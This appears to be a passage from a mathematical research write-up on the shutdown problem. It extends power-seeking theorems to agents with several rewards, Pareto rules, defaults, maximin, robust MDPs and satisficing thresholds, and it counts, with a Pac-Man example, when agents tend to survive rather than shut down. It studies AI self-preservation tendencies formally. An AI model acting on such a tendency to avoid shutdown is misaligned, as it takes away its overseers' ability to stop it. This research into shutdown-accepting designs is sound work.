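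### Options that no weighted sum selects

Some options can't be selected by a weighted sum, even when the agent knows every option. An option is *Pareto-optimal* if no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Suppose Pac-Man must choose one of three sure outcomes, and the apple now scores (4, 4), while the ghost still scores (10, 0) and the cherry (0, 10). The apple is Pareto-optimal, because the ghost is worse on the second reward and the cherry is worse on the first. If the weights are w and 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, the ghost is worth 10w, the cherry 10(1 − w) and the apple 4. Either the ghost or the cherry is always worth at least 5, so no such weights select the apple.

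An even lottery between ghost and cherry has the expected reward vector (5, 5), which beats the apple's (4, 4) on both rewards. The lottery's weighted sum is therefore higher than the apple's for any non-negative weights that are not all zero. That sum is the average of the ghost's and the cherry's weighted sums, so at least one of those two must also be higher than the apple's. In general, an option is best or tied for best under some such weights exactly when no lottery over the available options beats it on every reward.

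The reward vectors of all possible lotteries form the convex hull of the available vectors. Maximising a weighted sum with non-negative weights selects only from the hull's outer edge, the side that faces higher rewards. When the apple scores (4, 4), the hull is a triangle whose outer edge is the line from ghost to cherry. The apple is the third corner, on the lower-reward side of that line. At (5, 5) it lies on the line and ties with the other two when the weights are equal. At (6, 6) it lies beyond the line and becomes a corner of the outer edge, so the agent chooses it whenever w is between 0.4 and 0.6. *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* (2023) cites work by Das and Dennis in 1997 and Boyd and Vandenberghe's 2004 textbook on convex optimisation for the result that weighted sums reach only the outer edge.

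The limit also appears in experiments. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared three learning methods on a problem where some Pareto-optimal solutions lie inside the outer edge. The weighted sum struggled to find them. Chebyshev scalarisation found several but not all, and Pareto Q-learning, which does not reduce the rewards to one number, found most of the solutions.

Chebyshev scalarisation measures how far each option falls short of an ideal point on each reward, weights these shortfalls, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal point of (10, 10) and equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for both the ghost and the cherry, and 3 for the apple at (4, 4), so the agent picks the apple.

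The gap closes if the agent can randomise. It can then choose between ghost and cherry with equal probability, so the apple at (4, 4) is no longer Pareto-optimal. For sequential problems, *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on an earlier result that the achievable reward vectors form a convex set when the agent can use any stationary policy (a fixed rule that assigns action probabilities to states). Every Pareto-optimal policy is then optimal for some choice of weights, though it may tie with others.

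When the weights are fixed, the tendency persists even if some options are unreachable. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the ghost, apple and cherry totals of 7, 4 and 3. The vector with the highest total, (10, 0), lands on each outcome in two of the six joint relabellings, so Pac-Man still survives in the four where it lands on the apple or the cherry.

If the table of rewards is fixed, weighted sums can prevent retargeting altogether. Suppose an agent can shut down in two ways, which score (10, 0) and (0, 10), and its only way to survive scores (4, 4). It shuts down under all non-negative weights that are not all zero, although survival is Pareto-optimal. If survival scores (6, 6), the agent shuts down with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and survives with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and swapping the weights changes neither result. A Chebyshev agent with equal weights and an ideal point of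 (10, 10) survives even when survival scores (4, 4).

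## Choosing among Pareto-optimal options

A weighted sum requires designers to decide how much of one reward is worth giving up for another. Designers who can't decide this can discard the options that others dominate and keep the Pareto-optimal ones. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which trains models on several objectives at once, applies this idea to whole policies. Its Pareto set contains every policy that no other policy in the same class dominates, and its Pareto front contains the reward vectors of those policies.

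In the Pac-Man fork with scores of (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10), all three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, so discarding dominated options removes nothing. Pareto optimality gives a set of options but assigns them no probabilities, so it isn't a decision rule. The four checks can apply only to Pareto optimality combined with a rule for choosing among those options.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the same gap in the informal argument for self-preservation. An agent may have several final goals, and staying active may help with one but conflict with another, so the argument needs an account of how the agent balances them. In the Pac-Man fork, the result can depend entirely on that account, since one way of picking favours survival under all six relabellings and another favours death under all six.

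### Asking whether a set contains a Pareto-optimal outcome

One way to avoid choosing among Pareto-optimal options is to give a set a score of 1 if it contains any of them and 0 if it doesn't. Turner and Tadepalli use a similar score for a single utility function, giving 1 to any set that contains a best option.

The proof for vector rewards covers this score because the score depends only on reward vectors and never decreases when another available outcome is added to a set. The score therefore has a 2-fold tendency towards survival.

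In the example, this result holds trivially. In each of the six variants, the ghost and at least one fruit are Pareto-optimal, so both sets score 1. No variant favours either survival or death, so the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 2 × 0. It would also hold with 1,000 in place of 2, or with death and survival exchanged.

Such ties are common with several rewards, but with one utility function they occur only when two outcomes have exactly the same utility. Suppose one outcome is shutdown and all the others are survival. If a table has at least two Pareto-optimal rows, every variant assigns at least one of them to a survival outcome, so no variant favours shutdown. A variant favours survival only if it assigns shutdown a dominated row. The more Pareto-optimal rows the table has, the fewer such variants there are, and there are none when every row is Pareto-optimal.

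### Picking at random

An agent can also pick uniformly at random among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the example, Pac-Man then survives with probability 2/3 in all six variants. This rule passes the four checks because it uses only the reward vectors and treats outcomes with the same vector alike.

Averaged over the orbit, the random picker and the agent that maximises the first reward are equally likely to be shut down, with probability 1/3. The random picker favours survival in all six variants, with a 1/3 chance of shutdown in each. The maximiser favours survival in only four, where it is never shut down, and is always shut down in the other two. Counting the variants that favour survival misses this equality because it ignores how strongly each one does so. In larger sets where one of N outcomes is shutdown, random picking leads to shutdown in 1/N of cases on average, however many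 outcomes are Pareto-optimal.

An agent could instead pick a random point on the Pareto front and then a random outcome with that reward vector. If the apple and the cherry both score (0, 10) and the ghost scores (10, 0), the front has two points, so Pac-Man dies half the time instead of a third of the time. In the other two variants, the ghost shares its vector with a fruit and Pac-Man dies a quarter of the time. The tendency still holds, because survival is more likely than death in two of the three variants and equally likely in the other.

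Random choice among incomparable options also matters when people supply the preferences. Developers often train a language model's reward on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, note that the annotator usually has to choose one answer, even if neither seems better. An annotator who sees the same pair twice may choose differently, and a system that assumes a complete ranking will treat this as a mistake. They conclude that such a system should allow for incomparable options.

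### Keeping a default

A third agent starts with a default and leaves it only for an option that scores higher on every reward. If several options do, it picks at random among the Pareto-optimal ones. If the default is the ghost, which stands for shutdown, Pac-Man dies in all six variants of the example because no fruit beats the ghost on both rewards.

The theorem doesn't apply because the rule depends on a specific outcome, which fails the fourth check. The default is a *fixed component*, a part of the rule that stays with a particular outcome while the reward vectors move.

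Relabelling can still change this agent's choice in other orbits. If the three vectors are (10, 10), (5, 5) and (0, 0), Pac-Man keeps the ghost only in the two variants where the ghost's vector is (10, 10). The next table compares the rules on the example and on all 36 tables that result from permuting each reward separately.

| Way of picking | Example: death / survival / tie | All 36 tables: death / survival / tie |
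|---|---|---|
| Score a set by whether it contains a Pareto-optimal outcome | 0 / 0 / 6 | 4 / 14 / 18 |
| Pick a Pareto-optimal outcome at random | 0 / 6 / 0 | 4 / 20 / 12 |
| Pick the highest product of rewards | 2 / 4 / 0 | 10 / 22 / 4 |
| Keep the ghost unless something beats it | 6 / 0 / 0 | 22 / 14 / 0 |
| Keep the apple unless something beats it | 0 / 6 / 0 | 6 / 28 / 2 |

The last two rows differ only in the default. Pac-Man survives more often with the apple as the default than under any other rule in the table, and he dies most often with the ghost as the default.

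If the default varies between agents along with the rewards, the theorem applies again. A goal then consists of a reward table and a default, and a relabelling applies to both. Each orbit in the example still has six variants, but the default is now the ghost in two of them and a fruit in four, so four variants favour survival. This count is appropriate for an observer who has no idea what the default is, but designers who deliberately choose shutdown as the default break the symmetry.

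Pac-Man's choice also depends on which options are available. Suppose the three vectors are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If he can choose only sure outcomes, he keeps the ghost in all six variants. If he can also toss a coin between apple and cherry, he no longer keeps the ghost in the two variants where it scores (4, 4), because the expected reward vector of the coin toss is (5, 5).

This is an odd reason to leave, since neither fruit is better than the ghost on both rewards. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) studies such cases. Under its Negative Dominance axiom, one lottery can be better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. The paper proves that this axiom conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough domain. Independence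 requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two is better. Agents that compare expected reward vectors satisfy Independence, so they must accept choices like Pac-Man's coin toss. An agent that followed Negative Dominance instead would keep the ghost in all six variants.

### How often nothing beats the default

The example is extreme because its two rewards trade off exactly. In general, the default rule keeps shutdown whenever shutdown's row is Pareto-optimal. Joint relabelling assigns each row to shutdown equally often, so the share of variants that lead to shutdown equals the share of rows that are Pareto-optimal.

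Suppose that there are N outcomes with k rewards each, and that all the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution. Let p(k, N) be the probability that no other outcome beats shutdown on every reward. With one reward, shutdown must have the highest score, so p(1, N) = 1/N. With more, rank the outcomes by their last reward. Shutdown is equally likely to have any rank. If it comes u-th from the top, only the u − 1 outcomes above it can beat it, and nothing does if shutdown is Pareto-optimal among those u outcomes on the other k − 1 rewards. Averaging over the ranks gives

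p(k, N) = [p(k − 1, 1) + p(k − 1, 2) + … + p(k − 1, N)] / N.

For two rewards, this is the average of 1, 1/2, …, 1/N. With three outcomes it is 11/18, which matches the 22 deaths in 36 tables. Applying the formula repeatedly gives

p(k, N) = hₖ₋₁(1, 1/2, …, 1/N) / N,

where hₖ₋₁ is the complete homogeneous symmetric polynomial, the sum of all products of k − 1 numbers from the list, with repeats allowed. For three outcomes and three rewards, the products are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/9. They add up to 85/36, so the probability is 85/108, or 79%.

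Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, list both formulas as well-known results. They don't discuss agents or shutdown, or link the formulas to the default rule. The next table gives the first formula's values for larger sets.

| Rewards | 10 outcomes | 100 outcomes | 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 51% | 14% | 3% |
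| 4 | 69% | 28% | 8% |
| 5 | 81% | 44% | 16% |
| 6 | 89% | 59% | 27% |
| 7 | 94% | 73% | 40% |
| 8 | 97% | 82% | 54% |

The default rule favours shutdown only if there are enough rewards: at least three for 10 outcomes, six for 100, and eight for 1,000.

Even with fewer rewards, the default weakens the tendency to survive. With 100 outcomes and one reward, survival is favored 99 to 1. The average ratio falls to about 18 to 1 with two rewards, 6 to 1 with three and 1.3 to 1 with five. Adding survival outcomes still helps survival, but each additional reward makes it harder for any of them to beat the default.

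Jacobovic and Zuk prove that the turning point is near the natural logarithm of N, which is 4.6 for 100 outcomes and 6.9 for 1,000. The probability that a given outcome is Pareto-optimal approaches 1 if the number of rewards grows faster than log N, and 0 if it grows more slowly. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, find a second threshold at about 2.9 times log N, or about 13 rewards for 100 outcomes, beyond which probably no outcome dominates any other. With 20 rewards, there are 9,900 ordered pairs of outcomes, and in each pair the first outcome has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of dominating the second, so the chance that any outcome dominates another is below 1%. The default rule then almost always leads to shutdown under every relabelling.

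For a fixed number of rewards k, Ilienko and Jin also approximate the expected number of Pareto-optimal outcomes as (log N)ᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)! when N is very large. The approximation is poor at the sizes in the table. For 100 outcomes and six rewards, it gives 17, while the exact figure is 59.

These percentages assume independent rewards. If two rewards rank the outcomes in the same order, only one of 100 rows is Pareto-optimal, and the default is Pareto-optimal as rarely as it is with one reward. If they rank the outcomes in opposite orders, as in the Pac-Man example, every row is Pareto-optimal, so two rewards are enough to make shutdown Pareto-optimal under every variant. Designers often use several rewards because their aims conflict, as speed and fuel economy do, so they may need fewer than six. Opposite rankings also mean that no number of survival outcomes guarantees a tendency to survive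 in every orbit.

The exact wording of the default rule also matters when scores are coarse. Suppose there are 100 outcomes and six pass-or-fail rewards, and each outcome passes each reward with probability 1/2. An agent that leaves shutdown for any option that is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one keeps shutdown about 4% of the time. An agent that requires the new option to be strictly better on every reward keeps shutdown about 99% of the time, because no option can be strictly better on a reward that shutdown passes. With continuous scores, the two rules are the same.

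### Bewley's inertia assumption

The default rule closely resembles a theory in economics. In 1986, Truman Bewley circulated a theory of choice that drops the *completeness* axiom, which requires a person to rank any two options or consider them equally good. The published version, *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), replaces the single probability distribution of standard theory with a set of distributions. One option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

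Each distribution then acts like a separate reward. Suppose someone thinks a coin lands heads with a probability between 40% and 60%, and can win or lose 1 by betting on it. A bet on heads has an expected value of −0.2 if the probability is 40% and 0.2 if it is 60%, which gives the vector (−0.2, 0.2). A bet on tails gives (0.2, −0.2), and not betting gives (0, 0). These two probabilities are enough to compare the options, because expected value changes linearly between them. None of the three options Pareto-dominates another.

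Standard theory predicts a bet in this situation unless the person thinks the coin is exactly fair. Bewley predicts no bet, but only by adding the *inertia assumption*, under which a person has a status quo and leaves it only for something better. Without this assumption, choices among incomparable options would be arbitrary. Bewley claims only that rationality permits inertia, not that it requires it.

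Inertia also answers the common objection that agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent holds an apple worth (5, 5), and someone offers it a cherry worth (0, 10) in exchange. Neither is better, so the agent might accept. It might then swap the cherry for a bruised apple worth (4, 4), since these are also incomparable, and end up with something worse than its first apple on both rewards. An agent that picks at random can make both swaps when the offers arrive one at a time, but an agent with inertia refuses the first. However, the agent with inertia may fail the test for the theorem, which the random picker passes.

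Whether inertia favours shutdown depends on what the status quo is. Bewley gives three versions of the inertia assumption. In the first, new alternatives arrive by surprise, and the status quo is whatever the person had already planned to do. In the second, the person expects the alternatives but uses them only if every plan without them would be worse than some other plan. This version also assumes that the new choices don't interact with the old ones. In the third, people can't plan for everything and change their approximate plans only when they see an improvement.

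An agent in the middle of a task usually plans to continue. If it unexpectedly gets the option to shut down, inertia makes it continue unless shutdown is better on every reward. If shutdown is equally likely to score above or below the plan on each reward, independently, the agent shuts down with probability 1/4 when it has two rewards and 1/64 when it has six, so adding rewards makes shutdown less likely. But if the agent plans to shut down at a set time and unexpectedly finds a way to stay on, inertia makes it shut down unless staying on is better on every reward. Designers have to make shutdown the status quo to get the behaviour in the table, because inertia alone doesn't guarantee it.

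Some related theories make it even harder to displace the default. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) notes that, under inertia, its model compares a low estimate of the alternative with a high estimate of the default. In *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020), one option is better than another only if its worst case is better than the other's best case. If this rule is applied to reward vectors on a common scale, an option replaces shutdown only if its lowest score is above shutdown's highest. With 100 outcomes and independent scores drawn from one distribution, shutdown survives 17% of the time with two rewards, 46% with three and 72% with four, so the turning point moves from six rewards to four.

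Economists have also modelled status quo bias without multiple probability distributions. *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) proposes a theory of rational choice that allows for this bias and includes standard choice as a special case. The default rule also includes standard choice as a special case, since with one reward it keeps shutdown only if nothing scores higher. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) describes a person who maximises utility within limits set by what they already own. Relabelling could redirect such an agent only among the options within those limits.

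In Gerasimou (2015), an agent facing incomparable options can also defer the choice. If Pac-Man can wait safely at the fork, deferring keeps him alive and leaves both directions open. If the ghost reaches him while he waits, deferring has the same result as going left.

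## Worst-case rules

Designers who can't decide how to weigh several rewards, and don't want to build in a default, can have the agent use a *maximin* rule, which picks the option whose worst score is highest. The name covers three different rules. The first takes the lowest score within each outcome and then averages over outcomes. The second averages each reward over outcomes and then takes the lowest average. The third uses one reward and several possible models of the environment, and scores each plan under the model in which that plan does worst. The power-seeking theorems cover the first two rules. Whether they cover the third depends on which risks the agent's plans share.

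### The lowest score, before or after averaging

An agent that values each outcome by its lowest score has an ordinary utility function, uᵢ = min(Uᵢ₁, …, Uᵢₖ) for outcome i, so Theorem A.13 applies as it does to the agent that multiplies its rewards before averaging. In the Pac-Man fork, the ghost (10, 0) and the cherry (0, 10) are each worth 0 and the apple (5, 5) is worth 5, so Pac-Man picks the apple. Two of the six joint relabellings assign (5, 5) to the ghost, so he dies under those two and survives under the other four.

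Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine rewards in the same order but replace the minimum with functions such as the geometric mean. They show that maximising the expected geometric mean is computationally intractable, even approximately and even in small tabular problems. A trained agent may therefore follow a procedure that takes less computation, and Theorem A.13 covers that procedure only if it also depends only on expected utilities.

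An agent that averages first scores an option x by the lowest entry of its expected reward vector xᵀU. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this rule to treat several goals fairly, as engineers do when they allocate shared resources. The extended result covers this agent, as it does others that average first. Certain outcomes need no averaging, so Pac-Man again dies under two of six variants. As with products, the order of averaging and taking the minimum matters only for lotteries. An even chance of ghost or cherry is worth 5 to an agent that averages first and 0 to one that takes the lowest scores first.

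If we permute the two rewards separately, both versions of maximin favour death in 10 of the 36 tables and survival in 22, and tie in 4. The agent that maximises the product of rewards gives the same counts, because the highest product and the highest minimum are in the same rows in all six joint orbits.

Maximin ignores every score except the lowest, so a policy can tie with one that dominates it. Suppose the three vectors are (5, 5), (5, 9) and (0, 10). The first two tie, although (5, 9) dominates (5, 5). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that at least one maximin policy is Pareto-optimal whenever the set of achievable reward vectors is compact, but that others may not be. The proof selects the maximin policy with the highest total reward. This tie-break depends only on reward vectors and passes the four checks. Under it, Pac-Man dies in two variants and survives in four. Breaking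 ties in favour of the ghost instead reverses those counts, as it did for the product agent.

Maximin also behaves differently from a weighted sum when designers fix the scores. An option's lowest score equals the lowest weighted sum it can get from non-negative weights adding up to 1, as if an opponent chose the weights after seeing the option. Designers therefore have no weights to adjust, and swapping two rewards changes nothing because the minimum does not depend on their order. In the earlier example, where the two ways to shut down score (10, 0) and (0, 10) and survival scores (4, 4), every such weighted sum leads to shutdown. A maximin agent that must pick a sure outcome survives, however the rewards are ordered.

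### When the agent does not know its environment

In a Markov decision process, an agent acts over many steps, and each action in each state leads to the next state with given probabilities. Agents often don't know these probabilities exactly, so a *robust* Markov decision process replaces them with a set of plausible ones, called the uncertainty set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a policy's robust return as its worst expected return over this set, and credits the approach to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* traces the idea back to 1973.

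Designers usually build the set by estimating the probabilities from past transitions and including every model within some margin of the estimate. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true model, the best robust policy has at least a 95% chance of earning its worst-case return or more.

When only the rewards are uncertain, each of the K candidate reward functions is one column of the reward table, and the agent maximises the lowest of the K expected rewards. This rule averages before taking the minimum, so the extended result covers it.

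Uncertain transitions are harder, because a plan then leads to a different lottery in each model. With M models, a plan is a family of options (x₁, …, x_M), one per model, and its value is the lowest of x₁ᵀu, …, x_Mᵀu. Applying the same relabelling to the utilities and to every lottery in the family leaves all M expected utilities unchanged, and therefore the value too. The argument behind Lemma B.9 then works for families as it does for single options. Turner and Tadepalli do not cover families, and this extension and the figures below are not theirs.

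The condition on copies becomes stricter, because one relabelling must turn all the lotteries in one plan into all the lotteries in another. Their order doesn't matter, since the agent considers only the lowest value. Suppose there are two models, and shutdown leaves the agent safely off in one and damaged in the other. Each of N survival plans has its own good result in one model and its own failure in the other. Swapping "off" with a plan's good result, and "damaged" with its failure, turns shutdown into that plan and leaves the other survival plans unchanged. This gives N copies, so the agent has an N-fold tendency to survive.

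### A risk that every survival plan shares

Now suppose that shutdown is certain, so the agent ends up off in both models. Each of the N survival plans leads to its own result in the normal model, but all of them lead to "captured" in the hostile model. Relabelling cannot turn shutdown's one certain outcome into a survival plan's two possible ones, so the survival plans contain no copies of shutdown, and the variants have to be counted directly.

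Let z be the utility of being off, c the utility of being captured and s₁, …, s_N the utilities of the survival results. Plan i has a worst-case value of min(sᵢ, c), so the best plan has a worst-case value of min(max sᵢ, c). Survival is strictly better than shutdown exactly when z is below c and at least one of the sᵢ.

Suppose the N + 2 utilities are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Survival fails to be better if z is above c, which has probability 1/2, or if z is above every sᵢ, which has probability 1/(N + 1). Both happen together when z is the highest of all N + 2 utilities, which has probability 1/(N + 2). The probability that survival is strictly better is therefore

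1 − 1/2 − 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) = 1/2 − 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)).

For N = 10 this is about 49%. Without the hostile model, survival would be better whenever z is not the highest of 11 utilities, which has probability 10/11, or about 91%.

A small case confirms the formula. With two survival plans and four different utilities, there are 24 relabellings. Survival is better in the 6 where z is the lowest utility and in the 4 where the only utility below z belongs to a survival result. In the other 14, shutdown is better because c or both survival results are below z. Survival is therefore better in 10 of 24, which matches the formula's 5/12.

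The result never reaches one half, however many plans there are. If survival is better, c is above z. Swapping the utilities of "off" and "captured" then makes shutdown better, because being off now has the higher of the two utilities and no survival plan can be worth more than the lower one. This swap retargets the agent from survival to shutdown, so by Theorem 3.6 the agent has a 1-fold tendency towards *shutdown* in every orbit. Each extra plan gives the agent another chance at a high sᵢ, but none can raise c, which limits the worst-case value of every plan.

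The remaining 49% depends on treating capture as an outcome like any other, so that it beats being off under half of the goals. But many goals reward only what the agent gets done, and a captured agent may get as little done as one that is off. If capture and being off have equal utility, no survival plan is strictly better than shutdown. The set of goals that give them equal utility is not closed under relabelling, because the condition applies to two particular outcomes.

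### Who carries the risk

Risk alone does not explain the loss of the tendency. The next table gives the chances for ten survival plans under several arrangements, again with independent utilities.

| Which options carry a risk | Survival better | Shutdown better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Each survival plan has its own bad outcome | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| All survival plans share one bad outcome | 49% | 51% | 0% |
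| All survival plans and shutdown share one bad outcome | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Only shutdown has a bad outcome | 98% | 2% | 0% |

When each plan has its own bad outcome, shutdown is best with probability (2/3) × (4/5) × … × (2N/(2N + 1)). This falls towards zero as the number of plans N grows, so each additional plan makes survival more likely to be the better choice. With 100 plans, survival is better 91% of the time. This tendency exists even though the survival plans contain no copies of a guaranteed shutdown.

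The theorem applies again when shutdown also carries the risk of capture. Swapping "off" with any survival result leaves "captured" where it is, so there are N copies. Survival is strictly better no more often than before, but shutdown is now strictly better only when "off" and "captured" have the two highest utilities. With ten plans, survival is strictly better 32.5 times as often as shutdown, compared with the guaranteed 10 times. In the remaining cases, the two options tie because capture is the worst case for both.

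The number of separate risks matters more than the number of plans. If a very large number of survival plans fall into m groups, each with its own bad outcome, the best plan in each group is worth about as much as that group's bad outcome. Survival is then better with probability m/(m + 1). With a thousand plans split between two risks, survival is better with probability about two-thirds, roughly the same as with two safe plans.

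The preference for survival weakens less when capture is less likely. Suppose that, under the hostile model, the agent is captured with probability q and its plan otherwise succeeds. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1 and there are very many plans, survival is better with probability 1 − q/2. That is 95% when q is 10%, and it falls to 50% only when capture is certain.

The calculation also assumes that the agent always chooses the plan with the best worst-case value. A Boltzmann agent is more likely to choose a plan with a given worst case when there are more such plans, just as duplicated outcomes raised the total probability under weighted sums. Suppose that being off is worth 1, capture is worth 0 and every survival result is worth more than 0. If the agent has ten plans for staying on, each of which could end in capture, then each has a worst-case value of 0. At a temperature of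 1, a Boltzmann agent chooses one of these plans 79% of the time, while a maximiser would always shut down.

### Which models belong in the set

Designers choose which models the agent guards against, and this choice can create or remove a risk that all plans share. The risk can be shared even if no single model endangers every plan. If the hostile model is replaced with N models, and in the i-th the agent is captured exactly when it follows plan i, capture is still the worst result of every plan. An agent that commits to a single plan is therefore in the same position as before.

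A common modelling assumption called *rectangularity* can have a similar effect across the steps of one plan. It allows the worst case to combine the worst transitions out of each state independently, which makes robust problems much easier to solve. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), an earlier paper with a similar title, objects that rectangular sets can be very conservative, because the probabilities in different states often depend on a few common factors.

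Suppose one guard blocks one of two corridors, and an agent tries one corridor, then turns back and tries the other if the first is blocked. If the uncertainty set includes only models with one blocked corridor, the agent always escapes. A rectangular set treats the corridors separately, so it also includes a model in which both are blocked, and the plan's worst result becomes capture. If every survival plan relies on trying both corridors in this way, capture is the worst case for all of them under the rectangular set and for none of them under the set that allows only one blocked corridor.

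The agent may also be able to learn which model it is in. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which one of two actions leads to a good state, but the agent doesn't know which. It finds out after one try, so a policy that remembers the result gets a higher worst-case reward than any policy that ignores the past.

In the shutdown example, such an agent could check for the hostile model, then carry out plan i if the environment is normal and switch itself off if it is hostile. The worst-case value of this cautious plan is min(sᵢ, z), which is never above z, so the plan can't beat shutdown on the worst case. When sᵢ is above z, the two tie on the worst case and the plan does better in the normal model. If the agent breaks ties by total reward across the models, it chooses a cautious plan over immediate shutdown unless z is above every sᵢ. For ten plans that happens 91% of the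 time, the same as with no hostile model. If it breaks ties in favour of shutdown, the figure stays at 49%.

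## Constraints, thresholds and fixed priorities

A maximin agent still looks for the best option by some standard, but other agents settle for any option that is good enough, or maximise one reward while keeping the others within limits. These thresholds and limits preserve the tendency to survive if they depend only on scores that are reassigned among outcomes along with the rest of the goal. If they stay fixed to particular outcomes, whether the tendency persists depends on which outcomes they rule out.

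### One threshold

In the earlier satisficing example from Turner and Tadepalli, the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 and the threshold is 3, so two of Pac-Man's three outcomes are acceptable in every variant. In four variants, one of those two is the ghost, and Pac-Man dies half the time, which is a tie. In the other two variants, both are fruits and he always survives. (The paper's caption says that two thirds of the variants strictly favour survival, but its table shows one third.) The 2-fold tendency still holds because two variants favour survival and none favours death, and 2 ≥ 2 × 0.

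Other thresholds give different counts.

| Threshold | Acceptable outcomes | Variants favouring death | Variants favouring survival | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or lower | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0, up to 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Above 5, up to 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In the first three rows, Pac-Man's average chance of death is one third. Lowering the threshold spreads that risk over more variants but does not reduce the average.

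The last row depends on how cases where no option is acceptable are treated. The formula in the paper gives every set of options a probability of 0 in those cases, which counts as a tie. But a real agent still has to do something, and if it shuts down in those cases, Pac-Man goes left in all six variants.

### Several thresholds

With several rewards, an agent can set a threshold for each and accept only options that meet them all. This rule uses nothing but expected reward vectors, so the extended theorem covers it as long as the agent also has a suitable rule for when no option qualifies. (The counts for several thresholds, and those for constraints and priorities below, are not in Turner and Tadepalli's paper.)

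With reward vectors of (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) and a threshold of 3 on both rewards, only (5, 5) is acceptable. Pac-Man dies in the two variants where the ghost has that vector and survives in the other four. If only the second reward has a threshold, (0, 10) is acceptable too, and Pac-Man again survives in two variants, with ties in the other four.

A threshold of 6 on both rewards leaves nothing acceptable, even though each reward reaches 6 in some outcome. With one utility function, designers can avoid this by setting the threshold no higher than the highest available utility. With several rewards, they have to check that a single option meets every threshold, and such an option becomes less likely to exist as thresholds are added. If there are 100 outcomes and each meets each threshold independently with probability 1/2, the chance that none is acceptable is negligible with three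 thresholds, 21% with six and 91% with ten.

When no option is acceptable, the agent's fallback can matter more than how it picks among acceptable options. If no variant in an orbit has an acceptable option, an agent that shuts down when nothing is acceptable will shut down under every variant. It also fails the check against naming outcomes, because its rule singles out shutdown. An agent that takes the option with the smallest total shortfall still depends only on rewards, so it keeps the tendency to survive.

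### The order in which an agent considers its options

The random pick among acceptable options is also an assumption. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives a standard definition in which the agent explores until it finds an action whose value is above its aspiration level, then keeps choosing that action. The agent therefore doesn't have to examine every action, but which acceptable action it takes depends on the search order.

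If the order is random, each acceptable option is equally likely to come first, and the agent behaves like the satisficer in the previous examples. A fixed order gives different results. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, the counts are as follows.

| Order of search | Variants leading to death | Variants leading to survival |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost, apple, cherry | 4 | 2 |
| Apple, ghost, cherry | 2 | 4 |
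| Apple, cherry, ghost | 0 | 6 |

If m of N outcomes are acceptable and the agent considers shutdown first, it shuts down in m/N of the variants. With 100 outcomes, it shuts down in 50% of variants when 50 are acceptable and in 80% when 80 are. Lowering the threshold therefore makes this agent shut down more often, but doesn't change a satisficer's average chance of shutdown. An agent that considers shutdown last never shuts down if at least two outcomes are acceptable.

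The order in which an agent considers outcomes often depends on the effort each one takes. Suppose the ghost is one step away, the apple three and the cherry five, and Pac-Man takes the nearest acceptable outcome. He then considers the ghost first and dies in four of the six variants. If the distances moved with the utilities, as a second reward would, he would always choose the outcome worth 10, which would be one step away, and he would survive in four variants. But the maze fixes the distances, so they stay the same when Pac-Man's goal changes.

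A preference for least effort does not always favour shutdown. It ranks shutdown last if a robot has to cross a room to reach its off switch but can keep working where it stands.

An agent that keeps a default as long as it is acceptable also follows a fixed order of priorities. With shutdown as the default, extra rewards make this agent less likely to shut down, the opposite of their effect under the Pareto default rule. For example, there might be 100 outcomes and six thresholds, each of which shutdown meets with probability 1/2. An agent that picks at random when shutdown misses any threshold then shuts down about 2% of the time, compared with 59% under the Pareto rule with six rewards.

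### Constraints that move with the goal and constraints that don't

A constraint limits the agent to a *feasible set* of options. For example, Pac-Man might maximise the first reward subject to a second reward of at least 4. Of the usual three vectors, (5, 5) and (0, 10) are feasible, and Pac-Man chooses (5, 5) because its first reward is higher. Moving whole vectors among the outcomes gives six variants. The ghost receives (5, 5) in two of them, so Pac-Man survives in the other four.

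Now suppose each outcome keeps the same second reward while the first reward takes all six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0. The constraint is then fixed, so the feasible set is the same in every variant.

| Second reward (ghost, apple, cherry) | Minimum | Feasible set | Variants leading to death | Variants leading to survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 4 | apple, cherry | 0 | 6 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 4 | ghost, apple | 3 | 3 |
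| 10, 5, 0 | 8 | ghost | 6 | 0 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | all three | 2 | 4 |

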